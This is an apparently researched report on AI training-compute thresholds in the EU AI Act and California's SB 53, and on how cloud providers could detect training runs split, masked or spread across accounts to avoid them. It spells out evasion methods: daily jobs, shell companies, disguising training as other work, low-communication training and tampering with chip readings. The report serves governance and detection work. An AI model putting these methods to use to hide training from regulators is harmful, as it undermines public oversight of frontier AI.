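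The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidelines. Developers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the threshold or they expect it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the July 2026 amendments did not suspend them, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

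The 10²³ figure comes from the guidelines and applies to models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on them.

Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers with annual revenue above $500 million have an additional duty to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Small and large companies therefore have different reasons to stay below the same compute threshold.

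The EU threshold is also less sharp than the $10,000 reporting threshold. A developer above it can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A developer that trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP therefore avoids the presumption but may still have to meet the duties for systemic-risk models.

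### Adding up the stages of training

Both laws add together the computation used in successive stages of training. The AI Act refers to this computation as "cumulative". According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run onward, unless another company significantly modifies it. Pre-training is the first stage and has usually been the largest. SB 53 counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

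Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in March, saves it, and continues with another 6 × 10²⁴ in June. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the EU presumption applies. Splitting a run into stages helps the developer avoid the presumption only if the developer also hides the connection between the stages. A bank, by contrast, would not add together cash deposits made three months apart.

Developers can also use a large model to train a smaller one, a process called distillation. Under the guidelines, the computation used to train the large model also counts toward the smaller one, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by releasing only the smaller model.

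Some questions about which computation counts toward a threshold are still unsettled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They warned that the word "cumulative" leaves measurement problems, because developers now combine training methods in ways that blur the stages. It is less clear what to count if one company trains a model halfway and another finishes it.

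A rule on fine-tuning can create a second threshold, as in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as newly covered only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues. A developer could have avoided new coverage by stopping just short of either figure.

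### The American proposal on cloud providers

Banks must report their customers' large cash transactions, but cloud providers in the United States have no equivalent duty to report large training runs. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. The rule would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models with potentially dangerous capabilities. Providers would have had 15 days to report, the same as banks have for a currency report.

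The proposal did not clearly say how large a training run had to be before a provider must report it. Fist noted in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that the proposal's only explicit technical figure was "at least tens of billions of parameters," and that it did not repeat the computation thresholds in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Two providers could therefore have disagreed about whether to report the same run.

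The Commerce Department did not complete the rule before Biden left office. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 order, one of the proposal's two legal bases. The other, a 2021 order from Trump's first term, concerned foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and remained a possible basis for checking customers' identities. As of December 2026, the proposal does not appear to have become binding. For now, the companies that run computing jobs keep the records, much as banks keep records of small deposits, so outsiders have to work from published models.

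### How many models lie near the lines

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave numerical estimates for 25 of them:

| Estimated training computation | Models | Estimates marked high-precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 1 |
| Over 10²⁶ | 2 | 1 |
| No numerical estimate | 8 | 0 |

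This list cannot be used to detect a surplus of models below 10²⁵, because Epoch AI was looking for models above that threshold. Epoch AI also mentions 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold, though it could not rule out that they were above it. If half of those were above it, they would outnumber the models in the table's first row.

Some of the models closest to the threshold could easily be on the other side of it. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2 used 10²⁵ FLOP, a round number that could mean slightly below or slightly above the threshold. The company said that the next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40 percent as much compute as GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless recorded 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2.5, reasoning that a better model had probably used at least as much compute as its predecessor.

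The data near 10²⁶ are even sparser. Four models had estimates between half the threshold and the threshold, and Meta was still training one of them. Two had estimates above it, but only xAI's Grok-3 was clearly over. Epoch AI estimated the other, Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ but thought the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵.

The timing makes these models a poor test of the laws. In mid-2025, the EU duties had not started and California had not enacted SB 53, although developers had known the EU threshold since 2024. The list would be more useful as a baseline for models whose development began after the duties applied.

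The 2023 order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations and was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. Grok-3, the first model known to exceed that size, came out in February 2025. Developers were probably only just reaching that scale, but an analyst might read the earlier absence of larger models as missing mass above the threshold.

### Errors in the estimates

Developers often publish too little to calculate a model's training computation directly. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's scores on standard tests, since models trained with more computation tend to score higher. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose computation was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen-2.5 72B, which used 7.9 × 10²⁴, and so wrongly placed the model above the EU threshold.

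Banks know the size of each deposit to the cent, but errors of this size in compute estimates would hide almost any cluster. Suppose 20 developers each stop at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid the EU duties, and the errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale. If the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, about nine of the 20 would be above the threshold. Only about two would fall between 8 and 10 × 10²⁴, where an analyst would look for the surplus.

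Epoch AI's general confidence scale also allows for large errors. Its best category, "confident," means an estimate has a 90 percent probability of being within a factor of three in either direction. The next category allows a factor of ten. The error should usually be much smaller when a developer reports the figure itself, but a developer trying to avoid a rule has the least reason to publish an exact one.

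Epoch AI's database also counts compute differently from the laws, recording fine-tuning separately from the main training figure. A model with 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 10²⁴ of fine-tuning would appear below the EU threshold, although its legal total is 1.05 × 10²⁵. A cluster below the threshold in these data could therefore include models that are legally above it.

### Ten expected models

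Even with exact figures, the small number of models would make bunching hard to detect. Suppose the fitted curve predicts ten models in the range just below a threshold. If models are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and chance alone would produce 15 or more about 8 percent of the time and 16 or more just under 5 percent of the time. An analyst would therefore need to find 16 models, 60 percent more than predicted, for the excess to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The bank that expected 400 deposits would need only about 434, or 8.5 percent more.

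The test would usually miss moderate avoidance. If three developers cut their runs to stay below the threshold, the expected number of models there would rise from ten to 13, and the test would detect this only 24 percent of the time. If ten did so, it would detect this about 84 percent of the time. Detection is harder near 10²⁶. If four models were expected there, as many as in the mid-2025 data, nine would have to appear for the test to detect avoidance.

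This calculation assumes that ten is the right prediction. If the right prediction were 12, chance alone would produce 16 or more models about 16 percent of the time. An error of that size is quite possible. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that the distribution of model sizes varied so much from year to year that the choice of base year for a forecast could change the predicted number of models twofold.

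Models are not independent either, because one developer may train several on the same chips with similar budgets. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both from OpenAI, are 2.1 and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single company could account for much of a cluster, like the restaurant that makes 120 similar deposits.

Clustering will be easier to detect as the number of models grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, which leaves about 84 in between. If those were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 25 would fall between half of California's 10²⁶ threshold and the threshold itself. An analyst would need to find about 34 in that range to conclude that models cluster there.

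More models already fall around the Commission's 10²³ threshold. Epoch AI counted at least 324 that were probably above it by May 2025, but only 84 of these had specific compute estimates and were notable enough for its main database. Models of this size also get less public attention, so a test for bunching there would have a larger sample but less accurate data.

Forecasts that ignore regulation could in principle show how training runs would be distributed without thresholds, but the range of Epoch AI's projections is probably too wide for this. The projections leave out the effect of laws, so a shortfall of models above a threshold might suggest avoidance. However, the scenarios for the start of 2027 ranged from about 10 to about 80 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and almost any actual number would fit one of them.

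### Other reasons for the size of a run

Most training runs reach the limit of their budget before they reach a legal compute threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars. A company that stops at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have spent its budget, reached the end of its cluster reservation, or wanted to release the model before a competitor did.

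Developers also choose round numbers. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 10 percent below the EU threshold, but the developer might have chosen both figures without considering the law. Trades of 0.1 Bitcoin caused the same problem on cryptocurrency exchanges.

Better methods reduce the computation a developer needs. Estimates of the reduction range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. If it is threefold, a model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year would take about 6.7 × 10²⁴ this year, and so fall below the EU threshold even if the developer wasn't trying to avoid it.

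Avoidance is most plausible for developers planning training runs only slightly above a threshold. In Epoch AI's median projection, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be about 75 times the California threshold. A company planning such a run would have to cut its computation by almost 99 percent to avoid the duties in SB 53, and it would no longer have a leading model. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations would have to cut about 9 percent.

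If that developer does stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, it has trained a smaller model and broken no rule. A bank customer who deposits $9,500 and keeps the rest at home similarly stays below a threshold, but may be committing a crime. A developer that splits a run wants the larger model. If it reports the total compute honestly, the model appears above the threshold, but if it reports only one stage, the published figure could be almost any size below it.

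### The Danish assumptions and computing jobs

An analyst with access to computing records could test individual jobs instead of finished models. The method that Jensen and colleagues used at Spar Nord would then depend on their two untested assumptions, that people do not split the very largest amounts and that those who split keep the pieces just below the threshold.

The assumption about the largest amounts looks doubtful for computing jobs. Compute thresholds are meant to catch the largest training runs, so a developer with something to hide could have the most reason to split those. Well-known companies are an exception, since they could not plausibly claim that a leading model they released took little computation. Even if nobody split the largest runs, there would be few to fit a curve to. In the median year, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the computation of the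 largest run.

The assumption that the pieces stay close to the threshold depends on each extra piece taking substantial effort. In computing, an extra piece can take very little. Developers routinely save a model's state during training so that they can restart after a fault, and they could end one job at a saved point and begin another from it. Training the pieces at the same time in distant data centers is harder, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data. A developer doing that would want fewer and larger pieces.

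At 40 percent of maximum speed, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer started a new job every day, each job would use about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 3 percent of the EU threshold, and a search just below 10²⁵ would miss all of them. Jensen and colleagues recommend simulations tailored to each new use of their method, partly because their own simulations split each transaction into only a few pieces.

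## How could a cloud provider detect a split training run?

A developer could split a training run into a new job each day, with each job far below a compute threshold. A provider that checks jobs one at a time would miss the run. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose that cloud providers instead add up the compute used by each customer's jobs.

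Compute structuring means arranging a training run so that it avoids being reported, much as a depositor might split cash into amounts below a reporting threshold. A developer can train a model in successive jobs, each starting from the partly trained model that the last one saved. The developer can also run several jobs at once that exchange updates to a shared model, or disguise training as other work, such as answering users' questions or forecasting the weather, which is called masking. The jobs may be in different accounts or with different providers.

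Splitting a training run into successive jobs resembles making deposits on successive days, and splitting it into simultaneous jobs resembles smurfing. Two $9,000 deposits carry no sign that they came from the same sum, but simultaneous parts of a training run normally have to exchange large amounts of data, and a provider can measure that traffic without reading it.

Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. They base this on assumptions about providers and report no experiments or error rates.

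### Five assumptions about providers

| Assumption | Support | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can train a leading model | Training costs around $100 million and needs specialized data centers | Smaller providers could run parts of the training |
| Providers can measure each job without reading the customer's code or data | They already collect most of the figures | Only some collect detailed data on each chip |
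| Providers can check who their customers are | They already hold names, billing addresses and payment details | One developer can use several companies |
| Providers may report large jobs to each other or to a central body | A few providers could exchange the data easily | Countries would have to agree on common rules |
| Developers want a new model within a reasonable time | Training typically takes about 100 days | A patient developer could train slowly |

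The second assumption has the best support. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the paper on which the proposal builds, examined what providers already know. For billing, providers record how many chips a customer orders, of what type and for how long, and from this they can calculate an upper limit on the computation. To maintain their equipment, they also record energy use, traffic between servers, and data entering and leaving the cluster. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are. Providers do not collect the customer's code, training data or settings.

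The first assumption is weaker than it looks because it concerns providers that could run the whole job. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, which they considered enough for a large training run at the time. Only a minority of these had AI chips, but probably well over ten could run part of a job.

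Some developers also own their data centers, so they have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal computing, but the company would then be monitoring itself.

### Sorting jobs by size, speed and connections

The first procedure sorts jobs into training, possibly training and not training. If the customer declares that a job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise the provider compares the job's total computation, its computation per second and the speed of the connections between servers with a set limit for each. The job counts as training if it reaches all three limits, possibly training if it reaches one or two, and not training if it reaches none.

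For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ on total computation at this stage, a hundred times lower because a job may be only one piece of a larger run. The table also uses a speed limit of 10¹⁸ operations a second, derived from another of their criteria, and assumes that every chip is an H100 running at its maximum speed.

| Invented job | Total over 10²⁴ | Speed over 10¹⁸ | Fast connections | Result |
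|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model on 4,000 chips for 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training |
| One day of a run on 10,000 chips | No | Yes | Yes | Possibly training |
| Running a chatbot on 2,000 chips in small, separate groups for 30 days | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly training |
| A university experiment on 64 linked chips for a week | No | No | Yes | Possibly training |
| Simulating the climate on 4,000 linked chips for 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training |
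| Rendering a film on 64 separate chips for a week | No | No | No | Not training |

This approach can detect the second job because a developer can make a daily job small in total, but the job still uses 10,000 chips at once. The procedure would also classify the climate simulation as training because it is large, fast and well connected, even though it trains no model.

Seferis and Fist accept such mistakes because they consider an unnecessary inspection much less harmful than a missed training run, and expect few companies to be large enough to need inspecting. They also argue that masking can only add activity, since a developer can run fake work beside the training but cannot remove the computation the training needs. This is convincing for the total amount of computation, but a developer can still reduce the speed of computation by taking longer, and reduce the traffic by using a training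 method that needs less communication.

### Adding up successive and simultaneous jobs

In the second procedure, the provider takes one customer's running and scheduled jobs, except those classed as not training. For every period the jobs cover, it adds up the computation in successive jobs and in simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data, then combines the two. It marks the customer for inspection if a total reaches the legal threshold, or if the total divided by the time it took exceeds the speed limit.

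Suppose a customer runs three successive 60-day jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations each. The first two total 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53. The third brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the provider marks the customer for inspection. If the customer had scheduled all three in advance, the provider would have known the total before the first job began.

The procedure as written leaves finished jobs off its list, so it would miss this total if the customer ordered each job only after the last had finished. Providers could easily fix this by keeping completed jobs on the list for several years, much as banks keep their currency reports for five years.

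A harder problem is that the procedure adds successive jobs together even when they are unrelated. A customer who trained five unrelated models with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations each would reach 1.25 × 10²⁶ without training any model above the threshold. Work on a single model also involves many experiments, and Egan and Heim note that development may take two to four times as much computation as the final training run. A developer whose final run takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore use up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ in all.

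Counting the operations that chips could theoretically perform causes more false alarms. Training runs usually reach 30 to 50 percent of the chips' maximum speed, so a run that performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations would be counted as 8 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶. A provider that records how busy its chips are could correct for this.

Providers could also look for a link between successive jobs. A developer that moves a partly trained model to another provider has to copy a very large file out of one cluster and into the next. If two providers recorded transfers of the same size a few hours apart, an inspector would have better evidence than a total alone. Seferis and Fist do not include this test, though providers already record the data entering and leaving their clusters.

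### A speed limit of about 1,000 chips

Seferis and Fist don't try to make secret training impossible. They want to make it so slow that the model is out of date when it is finished, and set the speed limit so that training a leading model would take at least three to four years. For a model at the 10²⁶ threshold, a three-year minimum gives

10²⁶ operations / (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

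The limit is equivalent to about 1,070 H100 chips running at maximum speed, or about 800 if the minimum were four years instead of three. At 40 percent of maximum speed, 1,070 chips would take about seven and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A provider that counted actual operations could therefore allow about 2,700 chips at that speed and still meet the three-year criterion.

The provider can detect successive jobs mostly through this limit. A series that reaches 10²⁶ operations in less than three years must average more than 1.06 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The average cannot be higher than the speed of the fastest job, so at least one job must exceed the limit by itself. In the three-job example, every job runs at about seven times the limit, so the provider would flag the customer during the first job, long before the total reached the threshold. The provider must still add up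 simultaneous jobs, because several that are each below the limit can exceed it together.

The limit depends on how many chips a customer uses, not how long they use them. If the provider applies it to single jobs, a customer who rents 1,100 H100s for an hour would need an inspection, even though the job could perform only about 4 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/25,000 of the threshold.

### How many ordinary customers would exceed it?

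There seems to be no public count of customers by number of chips. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Commerce Department, provides some evidence of how unusual large customers are. It reports that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips at the time usually had to negotiate with the provider. A customer at the speed limit would need about twice that many, so the provider's sales staff would probably already know the customer.

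Such a customer could still be far from training a model at the threshold. Heim and Egan calculated that performing 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s, 45 times as many as the speed limit allows. At their assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost at least $350 million. Renting 1,070 chips for a month would cost about $3.9 million, which many companies that train moderate-sized models or run a popular service could afford.

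A provider with 200,000 H100s has enough chips for at most 187 customers to be above the limit at any one time, and fewer if some rent much more. Ten providers of that size could have at most about 1,870 such customers. Inspecting that many would be a large task, but far smaller than reviewing the millions of alerts that large banks handle each year. Almost all of the inspections would probably concern ordinary customers, for the same reason that most near-threshold alerts at banks do.

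The limit would be much more intrusive if it used the European Union's threshold. Requiring 10²⁵ operations to take at least three years would allow only about 107 H100s, or 14 servers with eight chips each. University groups and small companies can use that many, and Heim and Egan's figures suggest that they could often rent them without negotiating. The upper bound on the number of customers would also be ten times as high.

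A provider could instead base the limit on the largest models of the day, which is closer to what Seferis and Fist intended. If training those models takes 75 times the California threshold, as Epoch AI's median projection implies for the end of 2026, the limit would be about 80,000 H100s. Very few customers would exceed it, but a developer could stay under it and still perform 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days at full speed. The provider would then have to add up the operations across jobs to detect the run.

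Better training methods are a reason to lower the thresholds, and Seferis and Fist recommend reviewing the thresholds regularly. If regulators cut the 10²⁶ threshold to a third each year, to match the rate of progress that Seferis and Fist cite, the speed limit would fall from 1,070 chips to about 360 after one year and 120 after two. If regulators left the threshold unchanged, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need only 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years, and a developer could train it in about four months without exceeding the original speed limit.

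### One developer with several names

The second procedure starts with a single customer's identity, so it would miss a developer that ran each of the three jobs through a different company it controlled. The provider would see three customers with 4 × 10²⁵ operations each, all below the threshold. The speed limit would still mark all three jobs for inspection, but each inspector would find a job well below the legal threshold. Simultaneous jobs are harder to detect, because each could stay under the speed limit too. Banks face the same problem when someone spreads deposits over several people or banks.

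In October 2023, Egan and Heim proposed identity checks for customers who buy large amounts of computing, modeled on the rules for banks. A provider would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, its tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The customer would say what the computing was for, and the provider would watch for a change in use, such as training by a customer who had planned only to run an existing model.

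Only customers above a high compute threshold would go through these checks. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of that threshold, so that providers don't discover too late that a customer has crossed it. They expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so that few honest customers would trigger a warning. They base this prediction on the cost of training and give no customer data to support it.

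These checks can connect companies that openly share an owner, but they are less useful if the developer arranges for someone else to appear as the owner. Egan and Heim recognize this risk and suggest that government investigators make spot checks, which they think is practical because few customers use so much computing.

Their December comment added that providers should share information about customers approaching the threshold. One method is private set intersection, in which two providers compare encrypted customer lists and learn only which customers appear on both. A provider could find out that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of computing at the other provider, without revealing its other customers.

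How well this works depends on the usage level at which sharing begins. Suppose providers share customers who have reached 50 percent of the threshold, the lower of the two warning levels. A developer with 6 × 10²⁵ operations at each of two providers would appear on both lists, revealing the combined total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. A developer who reached the same total with 4 × 10²⁵ at each of three providers would not appear on any list. Sharing from a lower level would catch this case but expose a larger number of ordinary customers. Encrypted matching also works only if the developer uses the same identity at every provider, since a second company with a different tax number would not match the first.

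American competition law may limit what providers can tell each other. Egan and Heim recommend that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission publish guidance, and note that both agencies have already said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to cause problems. Providers could avoid some of the difficulty by sending reports to a central body. Seferis and Fist suggest identifying customers in those reports by codes instead of names, but each customer would need the same code at every provider.

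This would probably require legislation or new regulations, since the American proposal on cloud providers never became binding. Seferis and Fist took their 10²⁶ threshold from the revoked 2023 executive order. California's SB 53 uses the same figure, so their arithmetic still applies, but the law imposes duties on developers, not cloud providers.

A legal duty may not be enough without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the cash reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but so did customers' attempts to avoid them.

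### Training that needs little communication

Seferis and Fist concede that their procedure would fail to connect simultaneous jobs that exchange almost no data, because it connects jobs by the data they exchange.

In ordinary training, chips share updates after every step. Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters, each update takes two bytes per parameter, and training involves a million updates. Two groups of chips would exchange about 800 gigabytes per update, or 800 petabytes over the whole run. Seferis and Fist would set the data limit a few orders of magnitude below that total, for example at 0.8 petabytes if they divided it by 1,000.

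Seferis and Fist discuss experiments in which developers reduced communication about 500-fold by sharing updates less often. The same reduction would leave 1.6 petabytes of data in this example, still twice the limit. Updates would also pass between the jobs at regular intervals, which could help an inspector recognize them, although the procedure measures only the amount of data. The experiments used four groups of eight chips to train models with up to a billion parameters, so Seferis and Fist doubt that the methods would work for the largest models.

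The margin in this example is small, however, and depends on where the provider sets the limit. A lower limit would catch training methods that exchange less data, but would also link more unrelated jobs that exchange data for ordinary reasons. Researchers have also trained parts of a model independently and combined them at the end, which requires hardly any communication during training. Seferis and Fist say that if this worked for leading models, governments might need chips that can prove what they have computed. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modeled training spread over many small sites and concluded that it could seriously weaken rules that rely on finding large clusters.

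### Trials of classifying jobs

An inspector's work would be much easier if providers could tell training from other large jobs. Heim and Egan list several signs that appear in records providers can collect. During training, a large group of chips usually exchange a lot of data with each other but send little outside the group. A service that answers users' questions sends a steady stream of data to many internet addresses, and its activity often drops at night.

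Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether readings from the chips can reveal training. They recorded nine measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They trained a classifier of 400 decision trees to label 30-second stretches of these readings as training or other work. It found 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of the rest. About 97 percent of the stretches it labeled as training were correct, though that share would be lower at a provider where training was less common than in their sample.

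The trial also shows why changes over time matter. Rahman and Tajdari tried a fixed rule based on how much calculation a chip does for each unit of data it moves. Of 286 configurations that were not training, 101 fell in the range typical of training. Seferis and Fist propose a different rule, but it also relies on fixed limits and would confuse some of the same kinds of work.

A good classifier could reduce the number of inspections. Suppose 187 customers exceed the speed limit at one provider, and 37 of them are training models. If the error rates in the trial held for whole jobs, the classifier would flag about 37 customers who were training and five who were not. Inspectors could start with those 42 customers instead of all 187. They would still have to find out whether any of the training runs were parts of the same larger run.

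Those error rates may not hold. Rahman and Tajdari used single servers with at most eight chips, and ran the jobs themselves instead of using real customers' records. They also tested many ways of disguising training. When the classifier had not seen a method before, it identified about 92 percent of the disguised training on average, but only 43 percent for the hardest method. Once it had examples of a method, it recognized that method every time, so providers would need to keep updating the classifier.

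A provider can also use network records to find out which chips are working together. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used since October 2024 on a large commercial training platform whose operator cannot see how customers organize their jobs. The system starts with each chip in its own group, merges the groups of any two chips that exchange data, and then combines groups that occupy the same set of servers. The paper reports that the system identified every training job correctly from one minute of traffic.

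Their platform hosts only language-model training, so the result does not show that the system can distinguish training from other work. It does suggest a way around part of the identity problem, because the grouping depends on which chips communicate, not on the account name. A provider could use it to connect simultaneous jobs that apparently unrelated customers run on its network. It would not connect successive jobs, which never communicate directly, and connecting jobs at different providers would require both providers to share their traffic records.

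All these methods depend on accurate records. A customer who rents chips normally can't control the provider's monitoring system, but a developer that owns its data center could alter the readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested a check that uses a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip instead of the operator's software. From 930 five-second recordings, they could distinguish training, running a trained model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models that were not in the classifier's training data. An inspector would need physical access to install the sensors, and would probably have to keep someone on site to make sure nobody interfered with them. A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips, so the inspector would also have to decide which ones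 to measure.
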